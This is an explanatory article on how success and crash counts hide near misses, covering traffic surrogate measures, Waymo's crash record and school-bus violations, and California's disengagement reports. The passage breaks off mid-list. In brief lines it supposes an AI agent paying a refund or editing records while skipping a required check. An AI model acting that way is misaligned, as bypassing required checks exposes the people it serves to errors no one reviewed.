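# How success and crash counts hide near misses in learned controllers, from self-driving cars to AI agents

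## Outcome counts, near misses and how closeness to a crash is measured

A learned controller, or policy, is a system that learns how to choose its actions from data or trial and error, rather than following rules an engineer wrote by hand. Examples include much of the software in self-driving taxis, robots that practised a task in simulation, and AI agents, which are language models that carry out requests by operating other software. Developers test such a system over many episodes, or runs, each a single attempt at a task that ends in success, failure or a time limit.

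Most scores for these systems are outcome metrics, which depend only on how runs end or on whether some listed bad event occurred along the way. Robots are usually scored by success rate, the share of episodes in which they reached their goal, often alongside a collision rate. Cars on public roads are usually scored by crashes per mile or per million miles. Counting crashes directly measures what people want to avoid, and it requires no theory about what would have happened next. For this reason, *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (Singh, Weng and colleagues, 2023), a study funded by the US road-safety regulator that compared 33 vehicle metrics, classes collision rate as "assumption-free".

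A yes-or-no result doesn't record how close a run came to failure. A robot that clears a doorframe by half a metre and one that clears it by a centimetre both count as successes. More information is lost as systems improve, because nearly every run gets the same result and an evaluator can learn only from the few failures. Small samples make this worse. A hundred runs without a collision are still compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true collision rate as high as about 3 percent, and it takes roughly three million crash-free miles to show with the same confidence that a car crashes less than once per million miles.

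In some of the closed-course car tests that Singh and colleagues analysed, cars with the same collision count differed widely in how often they came close to crashing. Two cars had no collisions, but one was less than three seconds from hitting the vehicle ahead, at current speeds, in 3.8 percent of recorded states, and the other in 15.3 percent. A third car did collide, though rarely, and was under three seconds away in only 5.4 percent of states. It therefore ranks below both collision-free cars on crashes but above one of them on time to collision, and anyone comparing the cars has to decide which ranking to trust.

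### How traffic engineers came to count conflicts

Road engineers met this problem in the 1960s. They wanted to know which junctions were dangerous, but crashes at any one junction are rare. Davis, Hourdos and Xiong point out in *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions* that even at a busy urban junction, a usable estimate may take several years of observation. Accident records were also unreliable.

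General Motors Research Laboratories developed the traffic conflict technique as an alternative in 1967, and *Traffic conflict characteristics* (Perkins and Harris, 1968) introduced it to the wider profession. *Evaluation of the Traffic Conflicts Technique* (Glennon and Thorson, 1975) describes the procedure. Two people sat in a car parked 100 to 300 feet from an intersection and watched it for a ten-hour day, in fifteen-minute samples. One counted vehicles while the other counted conflicts, using more than 20 written criteria for left turns, lane changes, cross traffic, red lights and rear-end situations. The observer identified conflicts by signs visible from the roadside, mainly brake lights and sudden lane changes.

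Glennon and Thorson report that an early trial in Washington, Ohio and Virginia found 25 to 65 conflicts per 1,000 opportunities and 3 to 20 accidents per 100,000 conflicts, depending on the type of manoeuvre. For rear-end situations, multiplying the two ratios gives less than one accident per million opportunities. An observer could record many conflicts in a day at a place where an accident of the same type might take years to occur.

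An "opportunity" in these figures is a mile, encounter or action in which the bad event could have happened. The number of opportunities, called exposure, is the denominator of the rate. The choice of denominator can change how two systems compare. Suppose two cars each have 20 close calls with pedestrians in 10,000 miles, but one met 500 pedestrians and the other met 5,000. Their rates per mile are equal, but the first car's rate per encounter is ten times higher.

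Conflicts can themselves serve as exposure. According to Davis and colleagues, the traffic researcher Hauer proposed in 1982 that the expected number of crashes equals the number of conflicts times the crash-to-conflict ratio, which is the chance that one conflict turns into a crash. Researchers have long tested whether that ratio is stable enough to predict crashes, with mixed results.

Brake lights are a crude sign of a near miss, since a cautious driver brakes early and an inattentive one may not brake at all. Hayward (1972), in *Near-miss determination through use of a scale of danger*, proposed replacing observers' judgment with a physical measure, the time left until two vehicles would collide. In a typical close call, this time shrinks to a minimum, then grows again after somebody brakes or steers away, and Hayward used the minimum to measure how close the vehicles came to crashing.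 Swedish researchers instead used the time left when a road user first begins to evade, and at urban junctions they called a conflict serious if that was less than 1.5 seconds.

### What makes a miss near

Hayward loosely described a near miss as an event that "produces more than an ordinary amount of danger" (quoted in Antonsson, 2024, *A General Measure of Collision Hazard in Traffic*). More precisely, a near miss is an event that caused no harm but would have if a small or chance circumstance had been different. According to *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026), later surrogate-safety work defines interactions as ordinary encounters in traffic, conflicts as interactions that approach a collision, and near misses as conflicts severe enough to deserve review. Analysts usually separate near misses from other conflicts by setting a threshold on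 some measure.

Most of the difficulty comes from the definition of a near miss being counterfactual. Nobody can observe a crash that did not happen, so an analyst has to say which circumstance to change and by how much. Davis and colleagues make this explicit with a small causal model of background conditions (speeds, distances, reaction times), an evasive action and an outcome. For each set of background conditions, they look for the weakest evasive action that still prevents a crash, and they treat the event as more severe the stronger that action has to be. Their model assumes that more evasion never makes things worse, which is reasonable for braking behind another car but less so for swerving into the next lane.

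A run's safety margin is how much worse conditions could have been before the run became harmful. A near miss is a run with a small margin. Some margins are measured in distance or time, and others in how many facts would have to change. For example, if an AI agent pays a refund without looking up the order, and the order turns out to be valid, changing that one fact would have made the payment wrong.

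### Four measures and where they break down

A surrogate safety measure is a quantity that engineers compute from behaviour and use in place of crash counts. There are dozens of these measures, and four come up repeatedly.

Time-to-collision (TTC) is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and course. For one car behind another in the same lane,

TTC = gap / closing speed

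where the gap runs from the follower's front bumper to the leader's rear bumper, and the closing speed is the follower's speed minus the leader's. When the car ahead is as fast or faster there is no closing speed to divide by. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026) sets TTC to infinity in that case, while *HERMES* (2026), a study of conflict prediction at signalized intersections, treats it as undefined when the relative speed is a millimetre per second or less. Infinite values make an average meaningless, which is one reason for reporting the lowest TTC of a run or the share of time below a threshold.

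Vehicles can be dangerously close while their time to collision (TTC) is infinite. A car that follows five metres behind another, both at 30 m/s, has an infinite TTC for as long as the speeds match, yet it would reach the leader's present position in a sixth of a second. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021) defines TTC generally as the earliest future time at which the predicted positions of two road users coincide. If the prediction treats each vehicle as a moving point, two crossing vehicles must reach the same spot at the same instant, which almost never happens, so TTC can be infinite even when they pass very close to each other. Newer versions predict the whole footprint of each vehicle and look for overlap. The simple formula can differ from these by roughly 20 percent, even below 1.5 seconds, according to work that Salah and colleagues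 review.

The deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) is the constant braking that a follower needs in order not to hit the vehicle ahead:

DRAC = closing speed² / (2 × gap)

Under constant deceleration a, a closing speed v falls to zero over a relative distance of v² / 2a. Setting that distance equal to the gap and solving for a gives DRAC, the minimum deceleration needed to avoid a crash. This assumes that the leader holds its speed and the follower brakes immediately. DRAC is zero when the follower is no faster than the leader, so it also fails to detect tailgating at matched speeds.

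Published DRAC values may not be comparable, because papers give different formulas. *The impact of the following vehicles behaviors on the car following behaviors* (2025) includes a factor of two in the denominator. *Reinterpreting Safety Thresholds as Neuron Spiking Thresholds* (2026) prints the formula without it, which doubles every result. A threshold based on one formula is therefore off by a factor of two when applied to values from the other.

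DRAC also equals the closing speed divided by twice the TTC, so it reflects differences in speed that TTC alone does not. A vehicle two seconds from collision must brake at 2.5 m/s² if the closing speed is 10 m/s, and at 5 m/s² if it is 20 m/s. The standard complaint against TTC, which Gettman and Head make in *Surrogate Safety Measures From Traffic Simulation Models*, is that a low value indicates that a collision is likely but not how severe it would be. Antonsson goes further and judges TTC unsuitable as a general measure of risk. Antonsson's company has patent applications on a competing measure, but this does not affect the arithmetic above.

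Post-encroachment time (PET) suits crossing paths. It is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it:

PET = time the second enters − time the first leaves

If a cyclist clears the crossing point at 12.0 seconds in the video and a car enters it at 12.4, the PET is 0.4 seconds, even if a point-based TTC was infinite throughout. PET is calculated from two observed times, so it requires no forecast of movement, but it is available only after the event and cannot trigger a warning. It has no value if the second road user stops short or turns away, so a car that screeches to a halt in front of a cyclist produces no PET.

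Minimum distance is the simplest of the four measures: the smallest separation between two bodies during a run. Calculating it requires only a record of both positions. Westhofen and colleagues define a forecasting version, the distance of closest encounter, as the smallest separation that a motion model predicts from the present moment on. The observed version doesn't account for speed, so passing half a metre from a parked car gives the same value at walking pace as at 30 m/s, although only the faster pass is alarming.

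These choices affect which situations are judged riskier. Singh and colleagues turned many of their metrics into comparable judgements, such as which of two recorded moments was riskier, and found an average agreement of 0.65, where 1 is complete agreement. On ordinary German highway traffic, the agreement between TTC and a variant that also accounts for acceleration was only 0.67.

### Two cars that do not crash

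Two cars each come up behind a slower vehicle at a closing speed of 10 m/s. The first starts braking at a gap of 20 metres, and the second at 8 metres. Both brake at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, until they match the speed of the vehicle ahead.

| | Brakes at 20 m | Brakes at 8 m |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 0 | 0 |
| TTC when braking starts | 2 s | 0.8 s |
| DRAC when braking starts | 2.5 m/s² | 6.25 m/s² |
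| Lowest TTC of the run | 2 s | 0.5 s |
| Minimum distance | 12.9 m | 0.9 m |
| Further delay that would still have avoided contact | 1.3 s | 0.09 s |

The two cars score the same in a crash count, but their safety margins in time, shown in the last row of the table, differ by a factor of 15. The margin also depends on the road. If rain had cut the available braking to 5 m/s², each car would have needed 10 metres to bring its closing speed to zero. The first car had 20 metres, but the second had only 8 and would have hit the vehicle ahead at about 4.5 m/s.

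The second car's lowest TTC is below its TTC at the start of braking because the gap at first shrinks faster than the closing speed does. For the same recording, Hayward's rule therefore gives 0.5 seconds and the Swedish rule gives 0.8. The choice of threshold matters as much as the choice of rule. With a limit of 1.5 seconds, only the second car has a near miss, but with the three seconds that Singh and colleagues used, both do. The 100-Car study, which filmed American drivers in ordinary traffic, took braking above 0.5 g (about 4.9 m/s²) as a guide to a near-crash. The first car could have avoided contact while braking well below that figure, while the second had to exceed it. Both braked at 7 m/s², however, so both would be candidates. A rule based on how hard a car brakes can pick up a driver who brakes harder than necessary.

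### Three different things called near misses

The discussion so far covers physical closeness, where two bodies come within a short distance or time of each other. People also use "near miss" for two other things, and the General Motors observers were already counting both in 1967.

In some near misses, someone else prevents the crash. In a left-turn conflict under the General Motors rules, the car turning across traffic causes the conflict and the oncoming driver brakes. The turning car may travel smoothly throughout, but its driver did nothing to avoid a crash, and a less alert oncoming driver might not have braked in time. With a self-driving car, the rescuer can be another motorist or a safety driver who takes the wheel, which California's rules count as a disengagement. Measures of closeness can miss these events because a good rescuer acts early, while the time to collision is still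 long. Counts of rescues can overstate the danger because nervous rescuers intervene more often.

The other is a rule broken without consequence. The observers recorded a car that ran a red light as a conflict whether or not any other vehicle was near. At an empty junction, such a car has no TTC, PET or minimum distance to anything, but it was safe only because the junction was empty, which was luck unless the driver had checked. The only evidence of danger is then the broken rule. A count of violations treats running a red light, which is usually dangerous, the same as crossing a solid line to get around a stalled lorry, which may be the safest thing to do.

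One event can be all three, as when a car runs a red light, a cyclist brakes, and they miss each other by a metre. The distinction matters most for systems without a body. An AI agent that edits records has no gap or closing speed, so the formulas above don't apply to it. The other two kinds can still occur, when a person steps in to stop the agent or when it skips a required check and turns out to be right.

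## Waymo's crash record and its school-bus violations

Waymo, the self-driving unit of Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in more than ten American cities. Federal rules don't require such companies to disclose how far their cars drive, but Waymo publishes its mileage, so its fleet offers the best available test of what crash counts can show. Its crash counts favour Waymo by a wide margin. But during the school year that began in August 2025, its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses illegally. They hit nobody, so these violations don't appear in the crash record.

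### Crashes per million miles

The raw data come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. Since 2021, its Standing General Order has required companies to report any crash in which the automation was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. Until an amendment in June 2025, the order covered almost any physical contact, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a release from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), estimates that people leave around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported. Comparing the raw counts would therefore make robotaxis look much worse than they are.

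In *Rise of the machines*, the institute's study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) dealt with this by reading the crash reports one by one. They reduced 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024 to 977 separate incidents. They then dropped incidents that happened off public roads, had a human at the controls or were not really crashes, which left 736 with usable descriptions. For each, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved driverless Waymo cars.

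Waymo's cars drove 49.96 million driverless miles in that period, so their crash rate was 1.28 per million miles. The human benchmark, 4.06 per million miles, is the number of police-reported crashes in the same urban areas and years divided by federal estimates of miles driven. It excludes freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 60 to 75 percent.

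| | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.56 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Austin is the only city where Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers, but that rate is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. That count is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, or from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. The Austin data also end eight months before the school-bus violations began there.

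Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers also varies by type of crash. In crashes between two vehicles, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle only twice, a rate 91 percent below that of human drivers. Other vehicles ran into the back of a Waymo 13 times, 40 percent below the human rate, though the confidence interval just includes no difference. Side-impact and angle crashes were 61 percent rarer, and injury crashes 81 percent rarer. The study included only three crashes with cyclists, too few for a firm comparison. They put Waymo slightly above the human rate, with an interval from about a third of that rate to nearly four times it.

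The weakest step is judging which crashes a reasonable person would report. Teoh and colleagues consider their count conservative because the reports mention police in only 68 percent of the "yes" cases and 42 percent of the "maybe" cases. But the reports also mention police in 16 percent of the 577 crashes the researchers ruled out. Across all three groups, roughly 180 crashes had police involvement, somewhat more than the 159 the researchers kept. Raising Waymo's count in the same proportion would increase its rate to about 1.45, still well under half the human rate.

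Other mismatches are harder to quantify. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes, and nobody has the mileage data needed to correct for this. In 31 of the 64 crashes the Waymo was empty, which lowers the injury rate because there were fewer people to hurt. These problems seem unlikely to reverse a threefold difference, though they may well change its size.

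Waymo's own safety page now covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas, up to June 2026:

| Crash severity | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The percentages correspond to about 183 injury crashes for the fleet, where average drivers would have had about 1,024, and three serious or fatal crashes, where they would have had about 58. The reduction varies widely by crash type. Waymo counts 15 injury crashes at intersections against an expected 404. It counts 88 rear-end injury crashes against an expected 169, so rear-end crashes make up nearly half of its injury crashes.

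Waymo's injury rates for its own cars and for human drivers are both more than twice those in the IIHS study. Waymo counts every alleged injury, scales the human rate up for unreported crashes, and weights it towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Yet the reductions relative to human drivers are almost the same in the two studies, at 82 and 81 percent. Two teams using different definitions and benchmarks reached nearly the same result, which is a good reason to believe it, although both relied on Waymo's mileage and crash reports.

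### What a crash-free distance proves

A simple formula, the rule of three, gives the most that a clean record can establish. If a system has r events per mile on average, the chance of driving N miles without one is e^(−rN). The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

e^(−rN) = 0.05, so rN = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/N

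Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, ran this calculation in the other direction. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that a self-driving fleet does no worse, it must drive

N = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. (Kalra and Paddock treat each mile as a separate trial and use ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸), which gives the same answer.) A single death along the way raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

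Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent reduction in the death rate. That would take a hundred cars about 500 years of nonstop driving. They concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety". At the time, Google's fleet had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles.

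That conclusion still holds for deaths but not for injuries. Kalra and Paddock estimated that demonstrating a 20 percent improvement in injuries would take 161 million miles, and Waymo has driven more than that. Its improvement is also far larger than 20 percent, and larger differences take fewer miles to detect. Waymo correctly argues that certainty depends on how many events its fleet has had and how far its rate is from the human benchmark. It makes this argument in reply to people who compare its millions of miles with the trillions that Americans drive. Once the benchmark is reasonably large, enlarging it adds almost no certainty. Waymo has now driven enough miles to settle the comparison for injury crashes, for airbag deployments, and for serious injuries and deaths combined. Even in the last category, where the fleet has had only about three crashes, the reduction is at least 85 percent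 after allowing for statistical uncertainty.

It is still unclear whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Waymo's tables combine deaths with serious injuries. Had nobody died in 271 million miles, the rule of three would put the upper limit at 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, which is the national average for human drivers in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. City streets are a fairer comparison, and there the IIHS data show 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion human-driven miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, average drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. With a number that small, one or two crashes more or fewer would change the conclusion. Even a halving of the death rate would take about 1.1 billion miles to demonstrate by Kalra and Paddock's formula.

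These calculations assume that the rate stays constant, but Waymo keeps releasing new versions of its driving software. Miles driven on an old release are evidence about a new one only to the extent that the two behave alike, and a new release can make one kind of situation more dangerous without changing the others. The school-bus recall, for example, applied to software from the 20 August 2025 release up to the 5 November release, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025).

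How much crash data can show about a single software release depends on the severity of the crashes counted. Quartz (2026) puts Waymo's total at just over 220 million miles at the end of March 2026, which implies about 17 million miles a month that spring. Over that monthly distance, average drivers would have had 64 injury crashes, while Waymo at its usual rate would have had 11. A release that drove no better than people would therefore stand out within weeks. Average drivers would have had only three or four serious-injury crashes over the same distance. Even a month with none would only put an upper bound of 0.18 per million miles on the release's serious-injury crash rate, barely under the human rate of 0.21.

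Driving conditions also change, and two of Waymo's 2026 recalls concern roads that its earlier city driving tested little or not at all. According to NHTSA, the software in one recall could slow the car and then drive it into standing water on faster roads, and in the other, cars could enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed.

### Passing stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that shows flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, and in Texas they must stay stopped until the signals end. The rule is meant to protect children who cross the road in front of the bus, where an approaching driver may not see them.

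In autumn 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, covering an estimated 2,000 vehicles. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), names media reports as the prompt. The crash-reporting system could hardly have provided one, since a car that passes a bus without touching anything has not crashed. (California's newer rules on notices of noncompliance and hard braking do reach beyond crashes.)

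Most of the known cases come from the Austin school district, whose buses carry cameras that photograph passing vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools another six. The cars had usually detected the bus. Waymo's recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes vehicles that stopped or were stopping for a bus and then drove on before its lights turned off or its stop arm retracted. One of the Austin cars drove on while a student was still in the road.

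Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to say that software updates had resolved the issue. The district replied that five of the violations had happened after that letter, as School Bus Fleet reports, and demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road during pickup and drop-off hours. Waymo refused. On 5 December it announced a voluntary recall, which it filed five days later for 3,067 vehicles. Although this was legally a recall, no cars had to return to a garage. Waymo told NHTSA that every affected vehicle had had the new software since 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo said, when it announced the recall, that it believed the fixes were sufficient.

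The passes continued, and by late January 2026 the district had counted 23, according to Education Week (2026). By then the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot issue regulations, had opened its own inquiry.

Its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reconstructs one case from video. Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January, a bus stopped on a five-lane street in Austin to pick up students. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a remote assistant a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. Another car went by before the assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car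 behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

In this case the software stopped the car and requested help, and a person gave it the wrong answer. Human help usually adds to a system's safety margin, but here it removed the margin that stopping had provided. Updating the driving software alone might not have prevented the pass. A simple tally of violations also records one for Waymo but omits that the car stopped first and that five other vehicles broke the same law within about a minute.

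On 25 March, a Waymo again passed a school bus while children were boarding, and Talk1370 reported that the NTSB had added the incident to the investigation. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the remedy was adequate. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports, citing the filing, that "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The filing lists eight traffic citations from Austin and marks the total number of incidents as confidential.

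That majority is hard to reconcile with the public figures, in which only nine of Austin's 23 violations came after 5 November (five of the first 19 and all of the next four). Either NHTSA knows of many later incidents that no public list includes, or it counts differently from the district.

Waymo says it has had no citations since March. If the cars had gone on passing buses at the autumn's pace, the school days between April and early November would have produced roughly two dozen more cases, so a true zero would be strong evidence of improvement. But a citation requires a camera, a reviewer and a decision to issue it, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the claim. A recall query is also only a set of questions, which may or may not lead to a new recall. In early December 2026 the public record contains no finding that the remedy failed and no report of a child hurt in any of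 these incidents. (The Waymo that hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January, causing minor injuries, is the subject of a separate NHTSA investigation. The child had run out from behind a double-parked car, and no school bus features in the account.)

### Per mile and per stopped bus

Public reports account for at least 24 illegal passes in Austin (23 up to January and one in March). Waymo had driven 21.1 million miles in the city by June 2026. That is 1.1 passes per million miles, or one every 880,000 miles, which makes the problem look negligible. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would need more than 70 years to cover 880,000 miles. Human drivers in Austin have three police-reported crashes over the same distance.

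But hardly any of those miles involved a stopped school bus, because the fleet also drives at night, on weekends, through the summer, and on many streets where school buses never stop. The relevant measure of exposure is the number of times a Waymo encountered a school bus with its signals on.

Waymo has not published that number. The closest figure comes from its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, who said in EVmagz that the fleet safely handles "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country. He did not define an encounter, which might include a bus moving in traffic with its lights off, and gave no figures by city. Austin accounts for about 8 percent of Waymo's published miles. If "thousands" means 2,000 to 9,000 a week, Austin's share would be about 30 to 140 each school day. The table applies three assumed values to the 23 passes documented by January, over about 90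 school days.

| Assumed encounters per school day | Encounters in 90 days | Passes per 1,000 encounters | One pass in every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 900 | 26 | 39 |
| 50 | 4,500 | 5.1 | 196 |
| 150 | 13,500 | 1.7 | 587 |

The lowest value allows for the possibility that most encounters involve buses that are not loading. A commuter who meets two stopped buses a week during a 36-week school year would break the law nearly twice a year at one pass in 39, and about once in eight years at one in 587. Most parents would find the first rate alarming, and some might accept the second. The per-mile rate is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to determine which applies. The cameras may also have missed some passes, in which case the values in all three rows are too low.

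The absence of collisions in 24 passes is weak evidence of safety. Applied to passes instead of miles, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/24, or about 12 percent, on the chance of hitting someone per pass. The real figure is surely far lower, because on most passes nobody is in the road. But even a chance of one in a thousand would be intolerable for a manoeuvre that a whole fleet repeats, and at that rate there would be almost a 98 percent chance of completing all 24 passes without a collision.

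### Waymo's defence and the critics' reply

Waymo has responded to the violations mainly by citing its crash record. When it announced the recall, it pointed to "twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers" (Bloomberg Government, *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025). In January, Peña noted that none of the incidents involved a collision and expressed confidence that Waymo's cars are safer around school buses than people are (Claims Journal, *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*, 2026). When the IIHS study came out, Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety offices, argued more generally that such technologies should be "judged by consistent data collected over millions of miles" and warned against overreacting to a viral video or an isolated incident (Smart Cities Dive, 2026).

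There are good reasons for this. Taking Waymo's cars off the road at certain hours would put some of their passengers into human-driven cars, which are involved in injury crashes about three times as often. Human drivers also behave badly around school buses, as some did on the morning of 12 January.

However, the pedestrian figures are averaged over everything the fleet does, and passing school buses is a tiny part of that. Waymo now counts seven pedestrian injury crashes where average drivers would have had 93. The cars could behave badly at every bus stop in Austin for months without noticeably changing that ratio. The claim that they are safer than human drivers around school buses may be true, but Waymo has published no rate for either that would support it.

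In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who has long criticised the industry's safety claims, asks what criterion a company should use to stand down when there is documented proof that its "computer driver" is breaking road rules in ways that would earn a person a ticket. An average crash rate doesn't provide one, because it can stay low while a specific fault persists. Koopman also points out that Waymo had options short of shutting down, such as putting safety drivers in the cars during school-bus hours. That weakens the argument that any restriction would send people back to worse drivers.

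The critics' case is stronger than the violation count alone suggests, because a fault in a software release is present in thousands of cars at once and recurs whenever the circumstances do, while one person's habit of creeping past buses affects only that person's driving. Such a fault might not appear in the crash record until a car hit a child. Still, a count of 24 violations isn't enough to show whether Waymo's cars are worse than the traffic around them. Two sets of numbers would largely settle that: how many stopped, signalling buses Waymo's cars met under each software release, and how many human drivers the district's cameras caught at the same stops.

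## California's disengagement reports and the measures that replaced them

Federal reporting rules cover only crashes, so they didn't cover Waymo's school-bus violations. California has required more than crash reports since 2014. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for self-driving cars, required every company testing them on public roads to report how often its cars had to leave autonomous mode. In April 2026 the DMV replaced those reports with counts of system failures, stranded cars, hard braking and traffic violations. The old reports produced a number that was easy to misuse, but they also recorded the times a test driver stepped in to prevent a crash, and the new counts may miss these.

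### What counted as a disengagement

Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a disengagement was a switch out of autonomous mode either because the technology had failed or because safe operation required the test driver to take over immediately. For cars with nobody at the wheel, the second reason was that the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required someone to deactivate the technology. The California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, gives the full wording.

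The two reasons describe different kinds of events, but a yearly total counts each event as one disengagement. In October 2021, a small rounding discrepancy caused the software of a Pony.ai test car to wrongly calculate that the car was not where it should be. The system shut itself down, and within 2.5 seconds the car had hit a road divider and a traffic sign. That was a failure of the technology. When a test driver brakes because the car seems not to have detected a cyclist, the software may be running normally, and the driver is correcting its mistake.

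Companies filed a report each year listing their test mileage and the circumstances and location of each disengagement. The last set covers December 2024 to November 2025. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), companies drove more than 9 million test miles in that period, 4.19 million of them without a test driver in the car to take over.

### Miles per disengagement

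Every year, news outlets ranked the industry by miles driven per disengagement. Baidu ranked first for the year to November 2019, when it reported 108,300 miles and 6 disengagements, or 18,050 miles per disengagement. Waymo reported 1.45 million miles and 110 disengagements, or about 13,200 miles per disengagement.

Chance alone could explain that order. Baidu's count of six is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a long-run average of about 2 to 13 over the same distance, or 8,300 to 49,000 miles per disengagement. Waymo's figure lies well inside that range. A year earlier, Baidu's figure had been about 206 miles. A nearly ninetyfold gain in one year suggests that something besides the software also changed, such as the routes or what the company chose to count.

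The DMV says the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". One reason to agree is that each company decided for itself whether safety had required a takeover. Google's first report, which covered testing through November 2015, listed 69 takeovers for safety. Google replayed them in simulation and concluded that its car would have hit something in 13. This is a thoughtful way to count near misses, but the count depends on the company's own simulator.

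California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), which explains the new regulations, describes the old reports as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". The legal definition was narrower, covering only failures of the autonomous system and takeovers required for safety. If the regulator could read its own rule that broadly, companies probably differed in which deactivations they reported.

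A company also reports more miles per disengagement if its test drivers wait longer before taking over. Suppose two companies each run the same software for 100,000 miles and meet the same 20 worrying situations, all of which the software could have handled alone. One company's drivers take over in 15 of them and the other's in 5, so the first reports about 6,700 miles per disengagement and the second 20,000. The second company's result looks three times as good only because its drivers were slower to intervene, and that delay could cause a crash in a situation the software can't handle.

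Routes affect miles per disengagement at least as much. A company can raise its figure by testing on wide suburban roads in good weather, while a company that moves to harder streets as its software improves may see its figure fall.

Finally, the reports left out cars in commercial service, because companies didn't have to report disengagements that happened under a deployment permit. According to the Assembly's paper, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, more than half of them with passengers aboard. As companies moved their best software into service, the reports came to describe mainly the systems still being tested.

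A falling disengagement rate would still be evidence of progress if a single company kept its routes and its instructions to drivers steady. *San Francisco County Transportation Authority Feedback on Proposed Regulations* (SFCTA, 2025) lists disengagement rates among five measures that the state should require at a minimum. The DMV at first planned to collect more of this data. California DMV's *Request for Informal Feedback*, which accompanied an early draft of the regulations, proposed monthly reports on disengagements, hard braking and stranded cars.

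The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *California DMV Draft Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) questioned whether disengagements were a valid measure of safety. Companies also argued that test drivers often take over for routine reasons unrelated to any fault. The DMV accepted the argument and removed the reports.

### The rules adopted on 28 April 2026

Waymo had proposed that the state instead compare each company's crash rate with that of human drivers. The DMV declined because small fleets have too few crashes for a meaningful comparison and because it wanted to notice problems in near real time.

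The DMV is right to count events more common than crashes, because it could learn little from crashes alone over the test distance it requires. Under the new rules, most companies must drive 50,000 test miles before they advance from one type of permit to the next. By the rule of three, a company with no crashes over that distance has shown only that its crash rate is probably below 60 per million miles. That limit is nearly fifteen times the rate of police-reported crashes among human drivers in the insurers' study of Waymo.

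The DMV chose four kinds of event, plus the mileage needed to turn them into rates:

- A system failure is a malfunction that prevents the driving system from reliably doing its share of the driving. Companies report each case in which a person took over because of one.
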